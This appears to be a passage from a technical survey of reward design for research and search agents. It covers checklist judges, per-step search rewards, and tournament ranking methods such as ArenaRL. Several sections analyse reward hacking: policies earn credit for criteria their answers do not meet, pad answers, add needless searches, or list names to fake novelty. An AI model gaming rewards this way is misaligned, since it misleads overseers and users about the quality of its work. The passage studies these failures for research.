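Late in training with the weak judge, most of the new credit went to criteria that the answers didn't meet. The same thing happened in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of such credit can rise because the judge makes more mistakes or because the policy runs out of real improvements.

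Some of the gain was real and carried over to HealthBench, whose checklists played no part in the training. The untrained model scored 0.214 on it. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 by step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, which doesn't match their own table.) The training reward kept rising during this period, so it didn't reveal the decline. Training with the strong judge ended at 0.316, which means the weak judge delivered about 60% of the improvement that the strong one did.

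In medicine, the two judges differ by only 0.04 in their agreement with human experts, but they had very different effects on training. One reason is that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that errs toward acceptance. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. Its macro-F1 is about the same as that of the judges in the ResearchRubrics study, though this comparison is loose because the answers and criteria differ. An agreement of 0.72 to 0.76 doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to train on.

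Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A heat-pump report might give the running costs but not the comparison with gas that the criterion also asks for.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. For instance, a recommendation to install backup heating might pass as an explanation of when a house needs it.
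- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The large share involving partly met criteria also shows a limit of yes-or-no verdicts. The prompt told both judges to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, but they still gave credit when they overlooked the missing part. Adding a third verdict for such cases and merging the verdicts afterwards, as StepFun does, may help, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

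One warning sign that training should stop doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same words without the checklist. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the checklist. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. Trainers can use the gap to decide when to stop, but it only measures progress by the checklist's standard, so it can't show whether the checklist itself is any good.

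Trainers can also give the judge less to do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model copies a value, such as a time or a number, from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't credit an answer that lacks it. Criteria that need judgement still go to an LLM judge, which can give half credit. This design made fewer errors that a policy could exploit, but Yu and colleagues tested it on questions about images. In a research report, the program could check prices and dates but not the quality of an argument.

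In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to make reward hacking easier to study. Because they know what the policy can exploit, they can identify when it starts doing so and test whether an automatic monitor detects it.

### What the checklist leaves out

A stronger judge can't reward or punish what the checklist doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the checklist in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the *untrained* one on 78.4%. They also scored both on several qualities from 1 to 7:

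| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble. A policy can therefore gain credit by adding material and lose little if some of it is wrong.

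How strongly the panel preferred the untrained model depends partly on the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. That is sensible in medicine, but it steers the panel against long answers, and no human readers checked the result.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that the damage depends on the subject. After training on checklists for clinical consultations, the model gave answers four times as long. Two judges that weren't shown the checklist preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. In science the two judges disagreed, and in dialogue and writing both preferred the trained model.

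A stronger training judge reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. (Mahmoud and colleagues don't explain why the medical loss is 0.95 here and 1.02 in the table.) The best of the four trained models won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

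Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a better checklist, so it's still unknown whether one would help. As next steps, they suggest weighting errors more heavily and adding more negative criteria, which DR Tulu's changing criteria are one way to do. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each group of rollouts on a random part of the checklist, so that template answers score well less reliably. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but can't add any that are missing.

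Research agents face the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from OpenAI's and Google's agents tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), though longer reports may contain more useful information. The experts who compared Goel and colleagues' research plans also found the trained model's plans needlessly complex.

Mehta and colleagues looked for gaming and got a more reassuring result. They trained a 4B model on about 900 prompts, each with many instructions, and the share of expert-written criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. They read answers from before and after training, looking for empty claims of compliance and padding, and saw no systematic decline. They give no counts for this check, and the result comes from a single training run.

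The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mehta and colleagues' judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 91% of criteria, nearly as often as the strong judge did. Mehta and colleagues also tested each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. When the task is to follow explicit instructions, a checklist can cover most of what the user wants, which is much harder for a medical question or a research report. In a second experiment, they trained a larger model on simulated office work, and it also improved on three outside tests of tool use, but none of this work involved research reports.

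### Errors hidden in a whole rollout

A judge may have to grade the searches and reasoning behind a report as well as the text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this on research agents. They took rollouts and reports from agents such as DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and had a language model plant one error in a single step or passage. Two annotators checked every pair. Each judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and detected the error if the original scored higher:

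| Location | Planted errors | Pairs | Best judge | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented or ignored evidence, shallow reflection, repetitive searching | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | Wrong tool, wrong or missing search terms, irrelevant results, wrong source, unsupported claims | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Report | Gaps, digressions, bad citations, missing evidence, invented facts, poor writing, incoherence | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

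Equal scores count as misses, so these rates don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 reasoning errors, which random scores would almost never produce, so it must have given most pairs the same score. In training, a tie would neither reward nor penalise the flawed version, so a policy could invent a source without losing reward.

Many of the planted errors are also small. One changes "admits" to "admit", another swaps two citation numbers, and a third replaces selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound. Real failures can be much cruder. In one report on Canada's autonomous weapons policy, the later sections broke down into strings of repeated words, which any judge should notice.

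Detection varied with the kind of error. GPT-5.4 caught the choice of a wrong tool in 10 of 11 cases, but only 37% of the wrong sources and unsupported claims in tool use. Readers of a research report depend on checks for that second kind of error, and the best judge at finding it, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 52%.

When the judge saw only the relevant step or passage, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports. Shallow reflection and digressions, however, were easier to detect in the whole text. In this test, the judge was also shown where the error was. A trainer doesn't know that and would have to grade every step, which takes more compute and creates more chances for false alarms.

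The judges in this study scored general qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, without a checklist for each question. That may explain much of the difference from DeepRubric's test, where a judge with evidence-based checklists preferred the original report to an altered one about 94% of the time. The altered reports also contained several wrong facts, which are easier to notice than a single error.

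## Rewarding single steps: from ReasonRAG to searches of dozens of steps

An outcome reward gives every search in a rollout the same credit, and a judge that reads the whole rollout misses many of the errors in its steps. Per-step rewards score each search separately. Since there isn't a stored correct answer for every search, trainers can get the score from a model trained to grade steps, an ordinary language model given the true answer, a measure of what the search contributed, or the results of continuing the rollout several times from the same point.

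### Where a step's score comes from

Process reward models had worked in mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong, but DeepSeek abandoned them in early 2025 while developing its reasoning model R1. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's warnings that a higher process reward doesn't necessarily bring better final results and that mixing process and outcome rewards can cause reward hacking and instability. Good training labels were also expensive, because people had to grade single steps.

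Xu, Li and colleagues tried again with search agents, in a method called PPR. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded steps from about 2,000 search rollouts. At each step, this model picks the principles that apply, such as relevance or consistency, awards points for each, and divides the total by the maximum. PPR then combines the resulting score, between 0 and 1, with the exact-match result for the final answer:

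**reward for a step = step score + outcome − 1**

A good search with a score of 0.8 earns +0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. A poor search with a score of 0.3 earns +0.3 or −0.7. No step in a failed rollout can earn a positive reward, so the agent can't benefit from step scores without answering correctly. The grader is the weak point, because on a test set with right-or-wrong labels for each step it was correct only 61.3% of the time, barely better than Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning (59.0%). Xu, Li and colleagues still report average scores up to 15% above those of earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

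Since then, many developers of search agents have stopped training a process reward model. A query and its results form a natural step, and trainers already have the true answer, so it is much easier to judge afterwards how a search helped. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a frozen language model grades each search by its usefulness to the final answer. Zhang notes that this critic sees the complete rollout and the reference answer. In the Curious rollout, the critic could mark the first two searches as useful and the third as redundant, and the trainers would convert each grade into a reward for that search.

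A third approach measures information. IGPO, short for Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, calculates how probable the policy finds the true answer before and after each search:

**reward for a step = log(probability of the true answer after the step) − log(probability before it)**

If a search raises that probability from 2% to 10%, the reward is log 5, or about 1.61. A search that leaves it unchanged earns 0, and a misleading one earns a negative reward. *RELACE* (2026) instead measures how much conditioning the policy on the outcome raises the probability of an action.

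StepSearch estimates information gain from reference searches. A stronger model breaks each training question into smaller queries, and the results of those queries show what a good search should find. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that StepSearch also scores the agent's queries by their F1 overlap with the reference queries. This can penalize rewording in queries, as word overlap does in answers. If the reference is "Britney Spears birthplace", the same words score 1, while "where was Britney Spears born" scores 0.5, although a search engine would probably return much the same pages for both.

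The remaining source is what happens next. Tree-GRPO goes back to random points in existing rollouts and continues from there in new ways, so several branches share an opening. Each branch gets an ordinary outcome reward, and its advantage has two parts:

**advantage = (reward − tree mean) / tree standard deviation + (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Suppose two trees have four branches each, all forking after the first search, and only one of the eight branches ends in the correct answer. That branch gets +4.38, of which 1.73 comes from the comparison with its siblings and 2.65 from the comparison across both trees. Its three siblings get −0.96 each, and every branch of the other tree gets −0.38. The four branches of the successful tree share their first search, so the comparison with siblings cancels out for that search and affects only the steps after the fork. The comparison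 across trees still gives the first search a total of about +1.5 in the successful tree and about −1.5 in the failed one.

Branching takes extra rollouts, and a search with dozens of steps has dozens of places to branch. GiGPO avoids the extra rollouts by finding separate rollouts that reached nearly the same situation and comparing what followed. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick the passage that probably decided the outcome, samples new continuations only there, and bases the score on those continuations.

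### ReasonRAG's comparison with outcome rewards

In May 2025, two months after Search-R1, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, argued that per-step rewards could get better results from far less data. Their method, ReasonRAG, values a step by the answers it leads to and prefers short routes:

**score of a step = average over continuations of (F1 of the final answer × α^(number of steps))**

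The factor α is at most 1. If it were 0.9, a route to the correct answer would be worth 0.73 with three steps and 0.53 with six.

GPT-4o explored 9,000 questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA as search trees. Running every continuation to its end took too long, so a language model that knew the answer also estimated the value of unfinished attempts. These estimates can go wrong, as in a published example that asks which of two films' directors died later. The language model gave 15 out of 100 to an attempt that had made only one search, which correctly found the first film's director. It gave 88 to a complete attempt that began with the same search. It had marked the first attempt down for being unfinished. Comparing steps taken from the same point should cancel part of this error.

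The final dataset has 4,603 questions and 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse next step. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO, an algorithm that makes the better response in a stored pair more likely relative to the worse one. These are averages over five datasets:

| Training | Questions | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0 | 32.8 |
| Imitation of the better steps | 5,000 | 23.9 | 32.0 |
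| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 | 28.9 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 | 39.9 |
| Search-R1, released model | 90,000 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| Per-step reward (ReasonRAG) | 5,000 | 34.5 | 42.3 |

The two kinds of training differ in more than the reward. The runs with outcome rewards followed Search-R1's method, in which the model learns from its own new attempts, while ReasonRAG learned from steps already generated by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Imitating GPT-4o's better steps helped little, so copying alone doesn't explain the result. But Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't apply DPO to pairs chosen only by the final answer, which would have isolated the effect of scoring steps.

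The outcome-reward run with 5,000 questions also looks like a failure. It ended slightly below the untrained model, and adding another 5,000 questions raised the score by almost 11 points. More data may well help, but a jump of that size suggests the shorter run was undertrained or unstable.

The comparison with Search-R1 is even less controlled. Zhang, Li and colleagues downloaded a Search-R1 model already trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whereas ReasonRAG's training questions came from three of the five test datasets. They tested both models with a retrieval model that Search-R1 had not trained with, on a copy of Wikipedia with relevant documents added. Any of these differences could explain ReasonRAG's lead in exact match, which is under two points. ReasonRAG also used fewer GPU hours in their comparison, but that count leaves out GPT-4o's exploration for ReasonRAG, which ran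 on OpenAI's computers.

### One set-up for four reward designs

Zhao and colleagues, whose finding about missing Wikipedia documents came up with Search-R1, removed most of these differences in May 2026. They rebuilt an outcome reward, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in the same code, all with GRPO, the same 9,000 training questions and at most four searches per question. They left out ReasonRAG and StepSearch, which need a stronger model to prepare the training data. After adding the missing documents, they trained three models. Two of these used both of two formats for calling the search tool: the JSON format called Hermes, which the Qwen chat models already knew, and the simple tags from Search-R1. The scores are average exact match over five datasets, in percent:

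| Model and tool format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |

The plain outcome reward won three of the five comparisons. IGPO did worst with the weaker models, losing nearly 16 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probability for the true answer is too unreliable to measure what a search contributed. On Qwen3-8B with Hermes, IGPO came within half a point of the outcome reward.

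Per-step rewards won the other two comparisons, but one of these wins depends on the batch size, which is the number of questions the agent attempts before the trainers start updating the policy. In the last row of the table, where the batch size is 32, Tree-GRPO beats the outcome reward by 41.3 to 39.6. At 64, the outcome reward leads by 44.9 to 38.3. The outcome reward also leads at 128, GiGPO leads at 256, and at 512 three of the methods are within 0.2 points of one another. On Qwen3-8B with Hermes, the outcome reward leads at all five batch sizes. The other per-step win is GiGPO's three-point lead on Qwen3-8B with tags, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test at other batch sizes.

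When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on questions that the original Wikipedia snapshot could answer, IGPO's per-step reward beat the outcome reward by 1.0 or 1.8 points, depending on which version of Wikipedia the agents used in training. Gains this small are hard to interpret because each score comes from one training run. They repeated the test four times, which reduces the noise in measuring a finished agent but not the variation between training runs.

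Set-up choices often mattered more than the reward. With the outcome reward, switching Qwen3-8B from tags to its familiar Hermes format added 7.1 points. Training on the completed Wikipedia instead of the original snapshot added 5.8. The snapshot also changed the ranking. When Zhao and colleagues both trained and tested on the original, GiGPO came first, the outcome reward came third, and only 1.1 points separated all four methods. A researcher who used the standard snapshot could therefore have reported a small gain for per-step credit that disappears when the missing documents are added.

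Final scores don't show what the agents learned about searching, so Zhao and colleagues examined single steps on another 2,000 questions. At each point in a trained agent's rollout, they had the untrained Qwen3-8B write the next query from the same history, then compared the documents that the two queries found:

| | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
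| Relevant documents found, trained agent | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Relevant documents found, untrained model | 41.7% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Documents already seen, trained agent | 4.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Documents already seen, untrained model | 7.9% | 7.6% | 36.0% | 8.7% |

Only GiGPO made the agent clearly better at writing queries, and that agent also stopped searching earliest. GiGPO discounts later rewards, so steps near the end of a rollout get more credit, which encourages short rollouts. IGPO's agent searched the most, and 40% of its results were repeats. The untrained model repeated results almost as often when given the same search histories, so the repetition comes mostly from continuing to search after finding the useful documents. Training with Tree-GRPO, by contrast, tripled the agent's rate of repetition. The outcome reward taught the agent to look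 in new places, although its individual queries became slightly worse.

Wu, Xie and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the retest, got a different ranking with Qwen2.5-7B. Tree-GRPO averaged an F1 of 52.5 over seven datasets, compared with 49.2 for the outcome reward, 48.4 for StepSearch and 47.8 for GiGPO. However, the outcome-reward run collapsed after 58 of 205 training steps, so its score comes from an early version of the agent, while Tree-GRPO lasted until step 147. The outcome reward scored 52.6 after a small fix, which put the marker that opens the agent's reasoning in the prompt so that training no longer changed the marker's probability. Tree-GRPO's lead may therefore have come from a more stable run.

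CalibAdv keeps the outcome reward but reduces the penalty on good searches in failed rollouts. It treats the documents found by correct rollouts for the same question as useful, then multiplies a search's penalty by the share of its documents that are not useful. If two of three documents are useful, an advantage of −0.58 shrinks to −0.19. Of the penalised searches, 44% had found only useful documents. With two further changes for stability, CalibAdv reached an F1 of 56.7. Halving the penalty on every search reached 55.1, so distinguishing good searches from bad ones added about 1.6 points. Having DeepSeek-V3.2 score the steps instead gave practically the same result as the document rule, but took three times as many GPUs and made each training step 67% longer.

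We can't tell from these experiments whether per-step rewards help in long searches. With two or three searches per question, an outcome reward has to be divided among only a few decisions. Zhao and colleagues also raised the limit from 4 searches to 32 in both training and testing. Scores fell by about 4 to 6 points with every method except Tree-GRPO, whose score was already lower and stayed about the same. Nearly all the questions need eight searches at most, so the higher limit added instability with little chance of improving scores.

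### Working backwards from the answer in long searches

BrowseComp questions can take an agent more than 100 steps. For such searches, *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answer. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question and its verified answer, and has the model search the web for the facts that connect them. One training question indirectly describes the skincare brand CeraVe. The clues the model recovered include that CeraVe products contain ceramides, that L'Oréal bought the brand, and that L'Oréal's founder graduated in 1904.

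The same model then scores every step of a rollout against these clues. Each step starts at 1.0, and the total stays between 0 and 2:

| What the agent does in the step | Change |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

In one failed rollout, the agent links ceramides to CeraVe at step 22 and gets a reward of 1.8. At step 35, it verifies two clues, which would earn 2.6, but the reward is capped at 2.0. At step 56, it drops CeraVe for a wrong candidate and gets 0.2, and at step 64 it submits a wrong answer and gets 0.

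Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in two stages. The imitation stage used 8,500 rollouts, including 3,000 with wrong answers, and gave high-scoring steps more weight. The reinforcement-learning stage used 1,000 questions and replaced GRPO's single reward with the step scores. After normalisation, each step also gets a quarter of the next step's score, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on. The final outcome therefore has almost no influence on decisions more than a few steps earlier, and in a long search the agent learns almost entirely from the clues.

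| Training stage | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | GAIA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 28.5 | 30.4 | 66.0 |
| Imitation weighted by step scores | 30.8 | 31.8 | 72.8 |
| The same, then GRPO with an outcome reward | 33.5 | 36.3 | 77.7 |
| The same, then GRPO with step scores | 37.3 | 39.1 | 81.6 |

The last two rows start from the same model, so this comparison is much cleaner than ReasonRAG's. Step scores added 3.8 points on BrowseComp and beat the outcome reward on all five benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used. Again, each row comes from only one training run. If the finished agent is allowed to discard its accumulated text and keep searching when its context window fills up, up to five times, it reaches 55.3% on BrowseComp. That 18-point gain is unrelated to the reward. For comparison, DeepSeek's far larger V4-Pro-Max scores 83.4%.

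This grading is expensive because one pass through 1,000 questions, with eight rollouts of up to 200 steps each, can take 1.6 million scoring calls. Two other methods from 2026 reduce the cost.

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores steps using a graph, built for each question, that links the relevant people, places and things to the answer. An entity *d* links away from the answer is worth 2^(−*d*). Suppose the question is where the director of *Inception* was born. Christopher Nolan is one link from London, so the first step to retrieve his name earns 0.5, and the first step to use it in the agent's reasoning earns another 0.5. "Science fiction" is further away and earns less. Once the graph exists, scoring adds about 1% to training time, compared with about 24% for a method that samples extra branches. The scores depend on a good graph. Deleting a tenth of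 the nodes lowered the result on BrowseComp-ZH from 22.2 to 19.4, just below the 19.7 from training with the outcome reward.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), the policy grades its own steps. For each failed rollout, a copy of the model receives the wrong answer and about five pieces of evidence for the question. The method then compares how probable each step is with and without this information. If a step is twice as probable with it, the penalty on that step is halved. If the step is less probable, the penalty grows, up to a cap. Successful rollouts keep their normal advantages. The method adds about 5% overhead to each training step.

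| Method | Model size | BrowseComp, outcome reward | BrowseComp, with per-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues (ABSeeker) | 4B | 33.5 | 37.3 |
| Graph distance | 8B | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Graph distance | 30B | 14.9 | 42.8 |
| Informed copy of the policy | 8B | 13.6 | 15.7 |

Each row compares two runs within the same project. The 8B gain from graph distance is about eight questions out of 1,266. The method scored below the outcome reward at all four other settings of the step reward's weight and distance decay. The 30B gain of 28 points is hard to explain by better credit assignment alone. The run trained with the outcome reward had improved on its starting point by only one point on BrowseComp, but by 14 on another benchmark, so something may have gone wrong with that run. Results from the other two methods suggest a smaller benefit of 2 to 4 points.

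Wu, Kuang and colleagues also found that the unit of credit affects performance. After 50 training steps on part of BrowseComp, the outcome reward scored 12.8 and their method 14.5. Weighting each token separately, with the same evidence, scored only 11.8. Unlike a whole search, a single word can rarely be judged sensible or not.

### Needless searches and other ways to inflate the score

If every step can earn a reward, an agent can increase its total reward by taking more steps. PPR's formula prevents this only in failed rollouts. When the final answer is right, an unnecessary search with a score of 0.4 still adds 0.4 to the total.

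IGPO's raw step rewards add up to the overall change in the log-probability of the true answer, however many searches the agent makes, so needless searches don't raise the total. But IGPO normalises the step rewards and discounts later ones before adding them up, so the total no longer equals that change. Zhao and colleagues think IGPO's agent searched too much because the information rewards dominate the update whenever the answer is wrong.

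Lu and colleagues write that ABSeeker's method suppresses redundant steps, but none of the scoring rules refers to redundancy, and verifying a clue earns +0.8 even if the agent has already verified it. Their agent made longer searches than the one trained on outcomes. Its accuracy also rose, so the extra steps weren't all redundant, but the results don't show how many were necessary.

Rewarding only what is new closes this gap. In the graph-distance method, finding Christopher Nolan a second time earns nothing. CalibAdv similarly withdraws its penalty reduction if a search's reasoning is more than 50% similar to that of an earlier step, or if more than one of its documents has appeared before. Agents can still fake novelty to some extent. An agent rewarded the first time it uses an entity in its reasoning could list every name in the search results, much as the Kaggle agent could have printed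 its own progress messages. Liu, Feng and colleagues report that their agent mentioned more of the entities it had retrieved, which is consistent with both better use of evidence and merely listing names.

Rewarding short rollouts, as ReasonRAG's α does, discourages padding but can make an agent search too little. GiGPO's agent averaged only 1.28 searches in the comparison by Wu, Xie and colleagues. Imitating a grader that has seen the evidence has the same effect. In experiments by Wu, Kuang and colleagues, the model needed 17.7 steps per question on its own but only 3.5 with the evidence in its prompt. Training the policy to directly imitate this informed copy cut its searches from 36.1 turns to 30.9 and lowered its accuracy, because it learned to stop early without having the evidence the copy had.

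A more robust guard is to let the outcome decide whether a rollout gains or loses, and let the step scores decide only by how much. The informed-copy method does this by changing the size of a penalty and never its direction. Liu, Feng and colleagues do it with

**advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × |outcome advantage| × step signal**

where the step signal lies between −1 and 1. In a failed rollout with an outcome advantage of −0.58, the best step gets −0.29 and the worst −0.87, so even perfect step scores can't make failure pay. The signal also compares each step with the average of its own rollout. A needless search that finds nothing new therefore falls below that average and loses credit, even when the final answer is correct.

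## Ranking an agent's attempts against one another: ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO

Most per-step rewards for search agents depend on a known answer, which a research report doesn't have. A judge that scores each report separately may also give eight attempts nearly the same mark. Two methods from 2026, ArenaRL (January) and Tournament-GRPO (May), instead have the judge compare the attempts with one another, then convert the resulting ranking into rewards.

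### When noise is as large as the differences

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a group of attempts at one example question and had a judge score each attempt several times. The repeated scores of a single attempt varied about as much as the scores of different attempts. Since the spread between attempts also includes the judge's noise, the real differences must have been smaller than they looked. The researchers expect this problem to get worse during training, because the attempts become more alike and their scores cluster in a range such as 0.8 to 0.9, where GRPO magnifies the noise.

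*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often such noise gives an attempt an advantage with the wrong sign, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. If the noise is as large as the real spread in quality, an attempt that is truly one standard deviation better than the average of its group of eight gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time. If the noise is twice as large, this falls to about 70%.

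A judge that sees two reports side by side applies the same standard to both. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested whether this makes rewards more stable by having a judge repeatedly assess the same answers to reasoning problems with images. The rewards had an average variance of 0.026 when the judge scored the answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. Because GRPO rescales both this noise and the gap between good and bad answers, the lower variance helps only if the gap didn't shrink just as much.

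*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well judges rank research reports. The benchmark uses reports on the same question that are close in quality and within 10% of each other in length. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs, picking the better report 92% of the time. Putting several reports in the right order was harder, and GPT-4.1 ordered four correctly only a third of the time. The best results from any judge were 70% for three reports and 61% for four, compared with 17% and 4% for guessing.

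In these tests, comparing reports also worked better than scoring them, but the judges had no checklist for the question. The "correct" order came from scores that other LLM judges gave using detailed criteria and that people then checked. The result is therefore a good argument for comparing reports when no checklist exists, but a weaker one when trainers already have a good checklist.

### How ArenaRL ranks eight attempts

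ArenaRL's judge is Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, where most of the method's developers work. It reads the question and two attempts, including their reasoning, tool calls and final answers. For deep research, half of each attempt's score is for the research path (the plan, tool use and coverage of the topic) and half is for the answer's relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. Judges tend to favour a report because of its position in the prompt, so the judge assesses every pair in both orders and ArenaRL adds up the scores.

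The agent writes one of the eight attempts by always choosing the most probable next token, and samples the other seven more freely. The judge compares each of the seven with this reference attempt to produce a provisional order. That order sets the seeds for an elimination tournament, in which the first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on. The seeding keeps strong attempts from eliminating each other in the first round. The final order depends on how far each attempt gets, and average scores break ties between attempts that lose in the same round.

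Seeding takes 7 comparisons and the tournament another 4 + 2 + 1, for a total of 14. An all-against-all contest takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. With 16 attempts, the totals are 30 and 120. ArenaRL then converts each rank, counting the best attempt as 0, into a reward:

**reward = 1 − rank / (number of attempts − 1)**

After GRPO's normalisation, the top four of eight attempts get advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the bottom four get the negatives of those values. These values are the same for every question, so ranking doesn't stop GRPO from amplifying noise. Eight equally good reports still get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, in an order decided by chance. The method helps only if the judge detects real differences more accurately by comparing reports than by scoring them.

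Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of contest on travel planning, with groups of eight. The win rate is the share of comparisons, ignoring ties, in which a judge preferred the agent's plan to a stored plan from a strong commercial model:

| Contest | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the reference only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
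| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All against all | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination used half as many comparisons as the full contest and came within 0.4 points of it, a difference of about one of the 250 test tasks. Its lead of 2.3 points over double elimination is also small enough to be luck, so the table supports using a tournament more strongly than it supports seeded elimination in particular. Group size made a bigger difference, since 16 attempts per question raised the win rate to 41.8%.

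### What the 64.3% win rate counts

The deep-research result looks far more decisive. On 100 test questions, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons with stored reports, while GRPO with each report scored separately won 25.2%. Both started from the same 8B model, which had first been trained to imitate examples from stronger models.

These win rates count only valid outputs. Many attempts ran out of context before delivering a report. The GRPO agent finished only 17 of the 100, compared with 99 for ArenaRL, so GRPO's win rate is based on just those 17, which may have been on the easier questions. If missing reports counted as losses, ArenaRL would win about 64% and GRPO about 4%, slightly less than the model before reinforcement learning.

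That makes ArenaRL's lead larger but judge noise a less convincing explanation. A judge can tell that a report is missing without detecting subtle differences. Yet GRPO training lowered the share of valid outputs from 32% to 17%, so something else probably went wrong in that run.

Another difference is that ArenaRL's judge read the whole attempt, while the GRPO judge read only the answer. ArenaRL's judge was prompted to favor searches without redundancy, which may have taught the agent to finish before its context filled up. Three of the seven test criteria also concern the research path, which the GRPO judge did not read.

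A later paper from the same group helps separate these causes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, added results for Pref-GRPO, an older method that compares all pairs of attempts. Its judge saw only the answers. The table splits the seven criteria into the three for the research path and the four for the answer:

| Training | Judge sees | Valid outputs | Wins, research path | Wins, answer | Wins, all criteria |
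|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 32% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| GRPO, separate scores | Answer | 17% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Answer | 96% | 53.1% | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| ArenaRL, tournament | Whole attempt | 99% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 64.3% |

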